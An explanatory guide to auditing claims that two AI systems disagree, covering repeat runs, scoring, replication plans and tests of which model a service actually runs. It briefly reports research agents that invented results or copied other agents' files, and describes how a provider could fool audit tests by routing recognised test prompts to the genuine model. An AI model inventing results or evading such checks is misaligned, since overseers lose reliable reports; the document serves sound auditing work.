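# How to audit a claim that two separately trained AI systems disagree

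## What it means for two AI systems to disagree

Two AI systems sometimes give conflicting answers to the same question. In the simplest case, system A answers yes, system B answers no, and the person reporting the conflict adds that different companies built the two systems. Auditing such a report means checking whether the evidence supports it.

A claim that two separately trained AI systems, A and B, disagree has two parts. The first is that the difference is real, meaning that if the same question were asked tomorrow in slightly different words, A would still answer yes and B would still answer no. The second is that the systems are independent, meaning that nothing they have in common pushes their answers together. Either part can be false while the other is true. Two products that run on the same model may differ reliably because their makers gave them different instructions, so the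 difference is real but the systems are not independent. Two models from unrelated teams may differ on one occasion only because each was almost equally likely to answer yes or no.

People act on both claims. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes using a second model's disagreement as a warning that the first model has made an error. The warning would be most useful when the first model is certain but wrong. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) had different language models label the data of published studies and found that switching models could change an estimated effect by more than 80%. Wrongly believing that models are independent also has consequences. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen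 models scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905.

### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute the probability of each possible next fragment of text. The architecture is the layout of this calculation, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect. Training begins with random initialisation, in which the developer sets the starting weights at random. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Fine-tuning is further, smaller-scale training on chosen examples or ratings, which turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another.

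The program usually produces an answer by drawing each fragment at random according to the computed probabilities, which is called sampling. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely fragments more likely to be drawn, and setting it to zero makes the program take the most probable fragment every time.

Users usually interact with a system, which is a model plus the operator's standing instructions and often a search tool. An auditor with black-box access can only send questions to the system and read its answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and its internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. An item is one question or case that the auditor puts to both systems. The scorer is the person, rule or model that decides whether two answers conflict, or whether an answer is right.

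### The two definitions

Two AI systems genuinely disagree when they interpret a question the same way but answer it differently. The difference must also persist when the question is reworded, and it must be larger than each system's run-to-run variation, which is how much its answers differ when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

Two AI systems can disagree whether one, both or neither of them is wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a testbed that runs many models on the same software tasks, notes that several different outputs can satisfy one task. Philosophers use the term "faultless disagreement" for cases where two people differ and neither has made a mistake, such as when they differ over whether Paris is more interesting than Rome.

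Independence is the absence of a common cause (shared weights, copied outputs, shared data or shared design) that would make two systems' answers alike. It is a matter of degree, and an auditor will never find complete independence among large language models because their developers draw on much of the same text.

A common cause makes two systems' answers more alike, so a genuine disagreement between related systems still counts. Their relation mostly weakens their agreement as evidence. *Beyond Leaderboards* treats agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness for this reason, and disagreement as strong evidence that something is worth investigating.

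### Four test cases

A single model can give different answers to the same question. Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business research and asked, ten times each with identical wording, whether the research supported them. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, ChatGPT answered true five times and false five times for several hypotheses, and even in the 2025 round average consistency was 86.8%. If a model answers yes nine times in ten, and each run is a fresh draw, two runs conflict with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If those runs were labelled as two different systems, a reader would see them disagree on the item almost one time in five. This doesn't meet the definition of disagreement, because the difference is no larger than the model's difference from itself. The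 two supposed systems also aren't independent, since they share one set of weights.

Two products can run on the same model with different instructions from their operators. If their answers differ on every repetition and every rewording, the disagreement is genuine, but it is between two sets of instructions. It would be wrong to report it as a disagreement between two separately trained models. Instructions alone may not change answers very much. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a trial in which prompts told models to imitate particular experts, using the experts' own writing and dissertations. The labels varied relatively little, and they varied much more between different companies' models than among models from the same company.

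Company names are only a rough guide to whether two models are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a Google model with one from the firm Writer and found that, on questions both got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The paper identified no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. That figure does not prove a shared origin, but it would be strange to call the pair independent without looking further.

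The third case is two models trained on the same data from different random starts. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with two such models, which shared a seven-billion-weight architecture and a training dataset but had separately drawn starting weights and a different ordering of the data. The paper treats the pair as independent and uses it to check that its test, which compares weights for signs of a common origin, does not wrongly flag models that merely resemble each other. That label is right for the test, but an auditor of answers needs a wider notion of dependence, because a gap or an error in the shared dataset can show up in both models. By the definition above, the two models are unrelated by ancestry but heavily dependent through data and design. If they still disagree on some item repeatedly and under every wording, the disagreement is genuine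 and is caused by the random start or the order of the data.

Last, two models may read an ambiguous question differently. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Where rules differ among the four UK nations, several chatbots answered as if one rule applied everywhere. Suppose system A gives the English rule and system B the Scottish one. Both answers may be accurate, and the systems do not disagree, however independent they are, because they answered different questions.

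AI systems probably often disagree because they interpret an ambiguous text differently. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared texts that two human readers labeled the same way with texts they labeled differently, and found much more disagreement among models on the second group. However, two people can also label a clear but difficult text differently, so the result does not show that all of the models' disagreements on that group come from ambiguity.

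### What else could explain the difference

When two recorded answers conflict, the systems may genuinely disagree, but there are four other possible explanations. The difference may be due to chance, the systems may have received different questions, the scoring may be faulty, or an answer may have come from a model other than the one named. All four problems occur in ordinary, careful work.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026), a study from the fact-checking company Lenz, tested AI systems from five companies on 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz's platform. Each system had to choose one of five verdicts: True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. All five systems gave usable verdicts on 997 claims. They were not unanimous on 63% of these, including claims where only one system differed from the rest. Disagreement between two systems ranged from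 24% to 51% of claims, depending on the pair.

The study ran each claim only once per model, so nobody can work out how much of the 63% is run-to-run variation, and it acknowledges that a rerun would most likely shift the numbers. Yang and Wang found that leading models differ on 16% to 38% of the items in two standard benchmarks. They argue that this is not random noise, since the evaluations used fixed prompts and deterministic decoding (no random draw). But these controls don't rule out sensitivity to wording. A model that assigns nearly equal probability to two options can give the same answer every time to one phrasing and the opposite answer to a phrasing that differs by a comma. The definition therefore requires rewording as well as repetition.

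Repeating queries does not rule out the other explanations for an apparent disagreement. Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, put 220 shopping queries to four chatbot services five times each. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of the queries produced a "repeatable factual conflict". Some of the conflicts were over prices. Two chatbots can each give the same price every time and still conflict because they looked at different shops.

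The Lenz paper acknowledges that two systems may differ by two verdicts because they are answering different questions: the scale may be vague, or the systems may assume different time frames or understand "Mixed" differently. Its prompt did specify the date as of which each system should judge the claim, which everyday questions do not. In Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, a reviewer asked three chatbots for the newest iPhone. ChatGPT and Gemini named the iPhone 18 Pro models, while Claude named the iPhone 17 series. If all three were answering as of that day and gave the same answers when asked again, this would be a genuine disagreement caused by one system's outdated information.

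The scoring method can make systems appear to disagree when they don't, or exaggerate a real disagreement. The Lenz study counted any two different labels as a disagreement, and on 400 of the 997 claims the furthest-apart verdicts were neighbours on the scale, such as True and Mostly True. Counting only gaps of two or more steps lowers the disagreement rate from 63% to 23%, and counting only True against False lowers it to 3%. The study's first version, Jordanov's *Beyond Benchmarks* of May 2026, used four labels, one of them "Misleading". In a Hacker News discussion, kostaj's *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed to the claim that all almonds grow in California. Every model but one answered False and the other answered Misleading, so they do not seem to disagree about the almonds.

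When a scorer compares each output with a reference answer, a low score can be the fault of the reference answer. *Doc2CI* (2026) had language models write configuration files for services that automatically build and test software, then examined 86 cases in which one model scored far above the others. The lower-scoring output was broken in only 18 of them (21%). However the doubtful cases are counted, the share of broken outputs is at most 37%.

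The last rival explanation, that some verdicts came from a different model than the one named, is the easiest to overlook. In the Lenz study, Claude Fable 5 returned no valid output for 145 claims, even after a retry. The researchers reran those claims on Opus 4.8, an older model from the same company, which answered all but three. So 142 of the 997 verdicts under Fable 5's name, about one in seven, came from Opus 4.8. This substitution is disclosed in a note but does not appear in the results tables.

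### What can tie two systems together

The closest tie between two systems is common ancestry, where one model's weights derive from the other's or both derive from a third model's. Researchers have built statistical tests for this. Some need the weights, while others, like those in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), need a developer's own training data. The next closest tie is copied outputs. A developer who distils a rival's model reproduces some of its habits without using its weights. Shared data can affect both systems during training, or when they answer if both search the web. Lenz tried to keep its own site out of the search results but still found it among the sources in 39 of 5,000 runs, ten of which cited Lenz's published verdict on the claim being tested. Shared design, meaning similar architectures and training methods, can lead two teams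 to the same mistakes even if they share no weights, outputs or data.

### Answers and beliefs

The word "disagree" suggests that each system believes something, and whether language models believe anything is disputed. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of what it takes to represent the world. Shanahan (2024) urges caution with such language in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, though he thinks the word "belief" gradually needs less caution as systems gain abilities such as taking in images.

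An audit doesn't need to settle whether AI systems have beliefs, because it compares their answers. Saying that a system "reads the question as" something is shorthand for which version of the question its answer fits. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers the term "quasi-belief": a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it believes the thing, whatever is or isn't going on inside. His view of what users are talking to fits an audit less well, because he ties each quasi-agent to a single thread of conversation, so two fresh conversations with one chatbot involve two quasi-agents. An audit treats them as two runs of one system and counts a conflict between them as run-to-run variation.

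### The order of the checks

The auditor first fixes the items, wording, settings and scoring rule in writing so that another team can repeat the comparison. The auditor then identifies which models are answering and whether they are related, repeats each item to measure run-to-run variation, and rewords the items to see whether both systems answered the same question. It is worth comparing the amount of disagreement with what the systems' accuracy alone would predict only after these steps. If one system is right on 90% of items and the other on 70%, they must differ on at least 20%. The auditor examines shared data and shared design last.

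Each step relies on the ones before it. Repeating a question is of little use if the provider may have switched models partway through. The auditor can't interpret a changed answer after rewording without knowing how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same. A disagreement rate that still includes misread questions and scoring errors will make two systems look less alike than they are and distort any estimate of how much they share. Data and design also come last because they are the hardest to establish from outside, as developers are often reluctant to disclose what they trained on. An auditor who has already traced both names to one model doesn't need to try.

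## Designing the comparison so that another team can repeat it

In a replication-style audit, a second team follows the auditor's written plan and tries to get the same result. The plan settles every detail in advance because competent people who examine the same evidence without a common plan often reach different conclusions.

### One dataset, many teams

In a many-analysts study, the organisers give many research teams the same data and the same question, and each team chooses its own method. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known 2018 study in which Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

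Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same survey data and a hypothesis about immigration and support for the welfare state. No two teams got the same set of numbers. The organisers tried to catalogue every decision each team made, but the decisions they recorded explained less than 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results. Reconstructing a team's choices afterwards, even in great detail, may not reveal why it got its answer.

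In the largest study of this kind, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) had at least five analysts independently re-examine one claim from each of 100 published papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original.

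Teams sometimes agree more closely than this. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 groups analysed the same recordings from a brain-imaging method that uses near-infrared light. At least 80% of them agreed on five of seven hypotheses. Agreement was lower where the earlier literature was weak or inconsistent.

Two auditors comparing the same pair of AI systems could reach opposite verdicts on whether the systems disagree if they choose different prompts and scoring rules.

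### AI agents as the analysts

In 2026 several groups repeated these studies with AI agents in place of the human teams. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used 150 separate runs of Claude Code, a program in which one of Anthropic's models writes and runs code on its own. Each run tested the same six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for a large American share fund. The instructions defined the quoted spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices), and all 150 agents found that it had fallen. But the instructions didn't define daily trading volume. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while sixty counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both findings can be right, because the price of a share can rise while fewer shares change hands.

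The choice of measure depended partly on the model. In a fuller version of the work, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex, and 34 measured volume by counting shares. If someone had picked one Claude run and one Codex run at random, the two would have measured volume differently about 59% of the time. That person could easily have reported that the two companies' systems disagree about whether trading rose or fell. The instructions did define the quoted spread, and the median estimate from both companies' agents was that it fell 6.2% a year.

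Results can still vary when every agent estimates the same quantity. Bertran and colleagues fixed that quantity in advance, then collected nearly 5,000 runs from four models on three datasets, including the red-card data. Independent runs still frequently reached opposite verdicts on whether the data supported the hypothesis. The wording of the prompt also affected the verdict. Prompts ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the agent to search for a supporting analysis, and the share of "supported" verdicts differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset.

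Repeated runs of one model can also agree because the model makes the same debatable choice each time. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 158 times on a task that 164 human teams had already done. On most of the six hypotheses, the model's estimates were less spread out than the human ones. For the hypothesis about clients' share of trading, the middle half of the model's estimates spanned 0.1 percentage points, against 1.2 for the humans. The paper attributes the smaller spread to the model's use of a narrow set of methods. On the more complex hypotheses, the model's typical estimate also differed from the typical human one.

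### Writing the plan

Suppose an advertising regulator hears that systems A and B disagree about which health claims are acceptable in advertisements. Its auditor might write the following plan, in which the numbers are illustrative.

| Entry | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Task | Judge whether an advertisement's health claim is acceptable under the attached rules |
| Items | 500 advertisements drawn at random from last year's complaints: 250 for the first comparison, 250 held back |
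| Model versions | The dated version of each model and the dates of access |
| Prompt, tools and settings | The full text of the prompt, web search off, temperature, five runs per item |
| Scorer | "Acceptable" against "not acceptable" is a conflict; "unsure" is not |
| Size of difference | The rate at which A and B conflict, minus the average rate at which each conflicts with itself |
| Threshold | The claim fails if the difference is below 10 percentage points |
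| Conclusion at stake | Which advertisements go to an investigator |

Most importantly, the claim must be one that a test could prove false. A test could disprove "A and B conflict at least 10 percentage points more often than each conflicts with itself, on advertisements like these", but not "A and B reason differently about health", since some difference will always turn up. After the 73-team study, the critic Engzell stressed that hypotheses need to be specified carefully. Breznau and Rinke (2023) wholeheartedly agreed in *Reply to Engzell*, calling this a key takeaway from their own findings. The threshold should depend on how the answers will be used. A difference of three points may not matter to a regulator with two investigators, but it might matter to a hospital.

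The plan should include the exact prompt, tools and settings. Huang and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.2 dated 11 December 2025, allowed no web search and published the exact prompts. Without such details, a second team may change several things at once and be unable to tell which one mattered.

The scorer needs the same treatment, because a reasonable change in the scoring rule can reverse the verdict. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao built a chain of AI agents that takes a published paper, lists the defensible ways of analysing its data and runs some of them. One agent chooses the statistical test before any estimate exists. For one economics paper, none of 180 analyses supported the published conclusion under the chosen test. A second model chose a different test, under which 38% of the analyses supported the conclusion. Both tests are defensible, but they answer different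 questions.

An auditor who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results can pick one that gives the verdict they want. Choosing the rule in advance prevents this, though the rule may still be the wrong one. If two scoring rules are defensible, the plan should name both and commit the auditor to reporting the results of both.

Someone who did not write the scoring code should check it. In Gao and Xiao's system no agent checks its own work, and across ten papers the reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy, plus about forty other major problems. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test. The procedure would have produced plausible numbers, so nobody would have noticed the error from the output alone.

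### Why some items stay back

An auditor who tries ten prompts and reports only the one where the systems differ most will overstate the disagreement, even if each prompt is sensible. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, show how strong this effect can be. They gave AI agents identical data and questions but opposite stated beliefs, for example for or against immigration. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then picked one to report. In the first round the two groups' results were nearly identical. The gap widened as the agents fitted more models, and again when they chose which one to report.

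Miao and colleagues then scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection to attitudes towards welfare. The gap between the effects reported by agents with opposite beliefs fell from 0.020 on the real data to 0.008, but it did not disappear. Since there was no true effect in the scrambled data, that gap came from how the agents searched for results and chose which to report.

An auditor can guard against fitting the prompt to particular items by holding some back. The auditor divides the items at random before starting, uses the first half to find faults in the prompt and the scorer, then freezes both and runs them once on the second half. If A and B conflict much less often on the second half, the auditor had probably fitted the prompt to the first.

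The held-back items should also stay unpublished, since developers may train on anything public. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data they were given.

### Recording every output

A final report can look sound even when its analysis was selected from many. Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer check their agents' 160 reported analyses for major methodological errors, and 86% passed. Three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields examined 40 of them, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%). Analyses from both sides of each question passed. For each analysis, the reviewers saw a summary like one in a published paper, which left out the 99 others that the agent had tried.

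The auditor should save each prompt as sent, each answer in full, the time, the settings and any version name the provider returns. The auditor should also record failures, retries and substitutions. Readers could discount 142 of Claude Fable 5's verdicts only because the Lenz researchers noted that an older model had supplied them.

*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes a good model for such a record. Its replication package holds the code, the configuration, the analysis plans, complete transcripts of the agents' work and hashes of the data. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Another researcher can use the package to regenerate the tables without paying for new model calls. The package is not yet in a public repository, but the author plans to deposit it in one once a journal accepts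 the paper.

The plan also has to include the rules for discarding answers. Bertran and colleagues discarded about a third of their 4,946 runs because an AI auditor found them invalid, often for good reason, since some agents had invented their results. But they discarded 18% of the runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% for Qwen3 Coder. Such unequal rates can create a difference between two systems or hide one, so whoever audits the claim should report the disagreement both with and without the discarded answers.

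### Giving the second team the plan but not the results

A second team that knows the first team's answer is likely to produce a similar one. Gao and Xiao tested this on their 150 agents. After finishing, each agent received written criticism from AI reviewers and could revise its work. Many changed their methods, but the spread of estimates hardly narrowed. Then each agent saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents using the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99% on several hypotheses.

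The agents mostly imitated what they saw. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches. In trial runs that did not strictly separate the agents, some found other agents' files and copied from them.

Human teams may respond to feedback for better reasons. In the study of 164 finance teams, the spread of their results fell by 47% over four stages of feedback. But agreement that appears only after people have seen each other's results can't count as independent confirmation, whatever their reasons. The auditor should therefore leave the results with a third party, or publish only a hash of them, until the second team has finished.

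### Three kinds of repeat

Before repeating the comparison, the second team should recompute the reported figures from the saved answers. This requires no new questions to either system and tests only the arithmetic and record-keeping. The check fails more often than one might expect. The Center for Open Science reports that reanalysts could precisely reproduce 77% of results when they had both the original data and code, but 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

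The most direct way to repeat the comparison is to give the same model versions the same items with the same prompts. This can show that the original result wasn't a fluke of one session or caused by a step the first team forgot to record. It doesn't test whether the models would also disagree on other items or with different wording.

A same-items repeat succeeds if the difference is again above the threshold and largely the same items produce the conflicts. Suppose A and B conflicted on 20% of the items in both sessions. If the conflicts fell at random, only about a fifth of the items that conflicted the first time would conflict again, and the matching totals would be a coincidence of two noisy sessions. The plan should therefore state what share of the original conflicts must recur. Once a provider withdraws one of the versions, this repeat is impossible and only the saved answers remain.

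The second team can instead keep the prompts and the scorer and draw new items of the same kind. This tests whether the disagreement holds for the task in general or only for the items the first team used. Because individual items can't be matched, the repeat succeeds if the difference again exceeds the threshold and runs in the same direction. If A was stricter than B on the first set of advertisements, it should also be stricter on the second. The first team can do a version of this itself with the held-back items, but a second team that draws its own sample also tests whether "items of the same kind" is defined clearly enough for others to apply.

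Social scientists have set a useful precedent for repeats on new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, and colleagues reviewed each protocol in advance. A replication counted as successful if it gave a statistically significant result in the original pattern, and 151 claims (55.1%) met that standard. An audit should require more than significance, because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough items. The number of items needed depends on the baseline, which a later section works out.

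In the most demanding repeat, the second team receives only the claim and writes its own items, prompt and scoring rule. If it also finds that conflict between A and B exceeds the threshold, the disagreement does not depend on anything specific to the first team's materials. Exact figures will differ, so the repeat succeeds if the second team reaches the same verdict on the claim, in the same direction.

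Failure is harder to interpret in this case. The disagreement may have depended on the first team's wording, or the claim may have been so vague that the two teams tested different things. The closest evidence comes from Gao and Xiao, who had a second company's models repeat their whole procedure on the same ten papers. The two runs reached the same overall conclusion on six papers. On three of the other four, they differed over which statistical method should determine the conclusion, not over any estimate. Two audit teams that reach different verdicts should first score each other's saved answers, since this quickly shows whether the scoring rule accounts for the difference.

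A detailed plan can lead different analysts to similar results. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and allowed them to deviate for good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's estimate. This test used only one team's method, and other teams may leave more unstated.

If many fresh designs are available, the auditor can also check how unusual the original one was. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If only two in a hundred reasonable designs show as much conflict between A and B as the first team found, the first team's figure mostly reflects its design. When Miao and colleagues applied the m-value to human teams' analyses of the immigration data, 13.5% of the analyses fell in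 the most extreme 5%.

AI agents can produce fresh designs quickly and cheaply, at about fifteen minutes and $1.68 per analysis in that study. But none of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents used a method of measuring change that 58% of the human teams had used, although the instructions may have steered them away from it. At least one of the fresh designs should therefore come from people.

### Whether the disagreement changes a conclusion

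A disagreement can pass all three repeats and still make no practical difference, and a modest rate of disagreement can overturn a finding. Yang and Wang's *Benchmark Illusion* is the most thorough demonstration of both.

The range of 16% to 38% given earlier for leading models comes from MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. GPQA has 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Any two models that scored above 60% on it differed on 17% to 32% of the questions, and models with similar scores got different questions right.

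To see how this could affect research, Yang and Wang simulated a drug-safety study to estimate how much a new antibiotic raised the chance of an adverse event such as a rash. Half of the 10,000 patients received the drug. The true effect was 1.0 on the scale of a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Three simulated annotators read the patients' notes and recorded whether the event had occurred.

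The first annotator flipped 15% of the labels at random, which made the two groups look more alike and gave an estimated effect of 0.62. The other two were right about 94% of the time, but their errors depended on whether the patient took the drug. One missed 25% of the real events among treated patients and 1% among untreated patients, and its estimate was 0.37. The other missed 3% among treated patients and 30% among untreated patients, and its estimate was 1.43. Under the study's formula, about 50% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients really had the event. The annotator that missed more events in treated patients would have recorded roughly 38% and 30%, so most of the drug's effect disappeared from its data.

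The simulation also shows that the rate of disagreement alone is a poor guide to whether two annotators would lead a researcher to the same conclusion. The two accurate annotators differ on at most 12.6% of the patients, since they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, yet one makes the drug look far safer than the other does. Two annotators who each flipped 15% of the labels independently and at random would differ on about 25% of the patients, but both would give an estimate near 0.62.

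Yang and Wang then re-examined two published studies. One was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Trained human graders had scored the pupils' essays, and their scores gave an estimated effect of 0.44 on argumentative writing in social studies. Yang and Wang had eight language models score the same essays with the same rubric. All eight found a positive and statistically significant effect, but their estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human graders' (0.73) gave only a modest estimate, while the model with the highest estimate had a correlation of 0.65. A model's correlation with the human graders was therefore a poor guide to how close its estimate would be to theirs. Averaging the models wouldn't have reproduced the human estimate either, since all eight estimates were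 too low.

The other study concerned economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. Human coders had found that the network was about 24 percentage points more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good economic news than with bad. Some of the eight models reproduced this finding, but two, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, gave the opposite result, with officials more likely to take the blame for bad news. Pairs of annotators differed on 29% to 66% of the news fragments.

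These two cases are limited evidence of genuine disagreement. Yang and Wang suggest that the models interpreted the task differently, which could easily happen when deciding whether a news item credits an official. If so, some of the conflict comes from different readings of the instructions, and rewording them would help to reveal it. The eight models also included small ones, though *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) found that newer models reduced such disagreement without removing it. Whatever the cause, a researcher who had used only one of the models would have published a finding that depended on which one they chose.

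Yang and Wang advise researchers to choose the model in advance where they can, and to rerun the main analysis with several strong but different models. An audit plan can include the same test by naming the conclusion that depends on the systems' answers and checking whether it changes with the system. In the literacy trial, the conclusion "the programme helps" still holds when the model changes. But if a school district funded only programmes with an effect of at least 0.3, whether it funded this one would depend on the choice of model. The advertising regulator can draw up its list of advertisements for investigation twice, once from A's answers and once from B's, and count how many appear on only one list.

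## Establishing which models are answering and whether they are related

The regulator's plan names a dated version of each model, but the auditor usually has only the provider's word that this version is answering. A service can run a different model from the one it advertises, or the same model as a supposed rival. The auditor should check which models are answering before asking whether they are related.

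### Whether the named model is answering

Providers have ordinary commercial reasons to swap models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that saves money by serving a model with 70 billion weights in place of one with 405 billion. The provider might also quantise the requested model, storing each weight less precisely so that the model costs less to run, or divert some requests to another variant when the requested one is overloaded.

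The simplest check is to ask the system what it is. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who are you?" to four open models 500 times each. At best, the answers identified the model's family and developer. When asked about size or quantisation, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A one-line hidden instruction usually made models from three other developers claim to be Meta's LLaMA.

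Another approach is to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell one model's prose from another's. In earlier work cited by Cai and colleagues, such classifiers were about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling a larger model from a smaller one in the same series. But when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate four models from their own quantised copies, with 10,000 training answers per version, accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, about the same as guessing.

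### Model equality testing

Model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The auditor repeatedly sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the named model, using the same temperature and other settings. The auditor then compares the answers in pairs, counting the positions where both have the same token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step.

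The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is based on the average number of positions at which two answers match. It is the average for two answers from the service, plus the average for two answers from the copy, minus twice the average for one answer from each. If the first two averages are both 30 and the third is 26, the statistic is 30 + 30 − 52 = 8. If the service ran the named model, all three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. The regulator's plan similarly subtracts each system's conflict with itself from the conflict between the two systems.

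To find out whether 8 is a large value, the auditor pools all the answers, then splits them at random into two sets and recalculates the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these splits that give a value of 8 or more. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis that the service and the copy are the same model.

The test often misses a subtle substitution. Cai and colleagues simulated audits with 25 prompts, each a random string from Wikipedia in one of several languages. When they replaced smaller models with quantised versions, the test flagged the change in fewer than 20% of the audits, and often in close to 5%, the false-alarm rate the test allows. A pass on a small model is therefore almost no evidence that the model has not been quantised. A provider can make detection harder still by sending only some requests to the substitute, so that most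 of the auditor's sample comes from the genuine model.

A provider that recognises the test queries can defeat the test by sending them to the genuine model and serving everyone else a cheaper one, so that the auditor certifies a model customers never use. The queries stand out because random strings of Wikipedia text don't look like ordinary customers' questions, and few customers send the same prompt dozens of times. The provider can also check incoming prompts against known test prompts.

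### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is harder for the service to recognise. It uses prompts like those of real users and sends each one to the service only once. The auditor repeats prompts only on their own copy of the named model.

For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the service and many from the copy, and scores every answer. At each step of an answer, the copy ranks all possible tokens by probability, with the most probable ranked 1, and the auditor records the rank of the token that the answer contains. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer full of unexpected tokens scores high.

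The auditor then ranks the service's answer among the copy's answers by score. If it scores higher than 37 of 100 answers from the copy, its percentile is 0.37, with ties broken at random. When the service runs the named model, its answer is one more draw from the same source, so every percentile is equally likely. Over several hundred prompts, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, for instance because a quantised model produces unexpected tokens slightly more often, a standard test of evenness (the Cramér–von Mises test) gives a small p-value. Zhu and colleagues reject the provider's claim when the p-value is below 0.05.

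The test assumes that the auditor's copy is faithful and that the auditor and provider use the same temperature and other settings, so an honest provider with a different default temperature could fail. The test also reduces each answer to a single number, so two models can differ in ways that the score doesn't reflect. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores and chose the average log-rank because it separated models best in their trials, but it may not do so for every pair.

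Zhu and colleagues tried their test on quantised models, fine-tuned models, entirely different models and models with a hidden instruction that weakened their safeguards. Given the same number of requests, it detected substitutions more often than model equality testing did. On live commercial services, its results agreed closely with those of other methods. The test's ordinary-looking prompts won't hide the audit, though, if the provider recognises the auditor's account.

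Both tests need a trusted copy of the named model, which an outside auditor doesn't have for a closed model such as Claude. But the equality test can compare any two sets of answers, so an auditor can run it on answers from the same service at the start and end of the comparison. A clear difference means that the model, its instructions or its settings changed in between.

Comparing product A with product B in this way is less informative. If the two are indistinguishable over many prompts, they probably run on one model, but if they differ, it may only be because their operators gave them different instructions. The auditor should then ask both companies which model they use, since no test on answers alone can establish this. Cai and colleagues also discuss secure hardware that can certify which model is running, but the provider has to install it.

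### Ancestry with the weights in hand

After identifying the two models, the auditor needs to find out whether they have common ancestry. The auditor can test this directly if the developers have published the weights or will let the auditor inspect them.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* sets out the strictest method, which tests the null hypothesis that the two models began from independent random initialisations. The paper treats only the starting weights as random and counts the training data, their order and all the developer's other choices as part of the training procedure.

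The method relies on a symmetry inside the models. Each layer of a language model contains a block that computes thousands of intermediate numbers and then combines them. Each number is produced by a hidden unit, which has its own incoming and outgoing weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the model's output, just as reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change the total.

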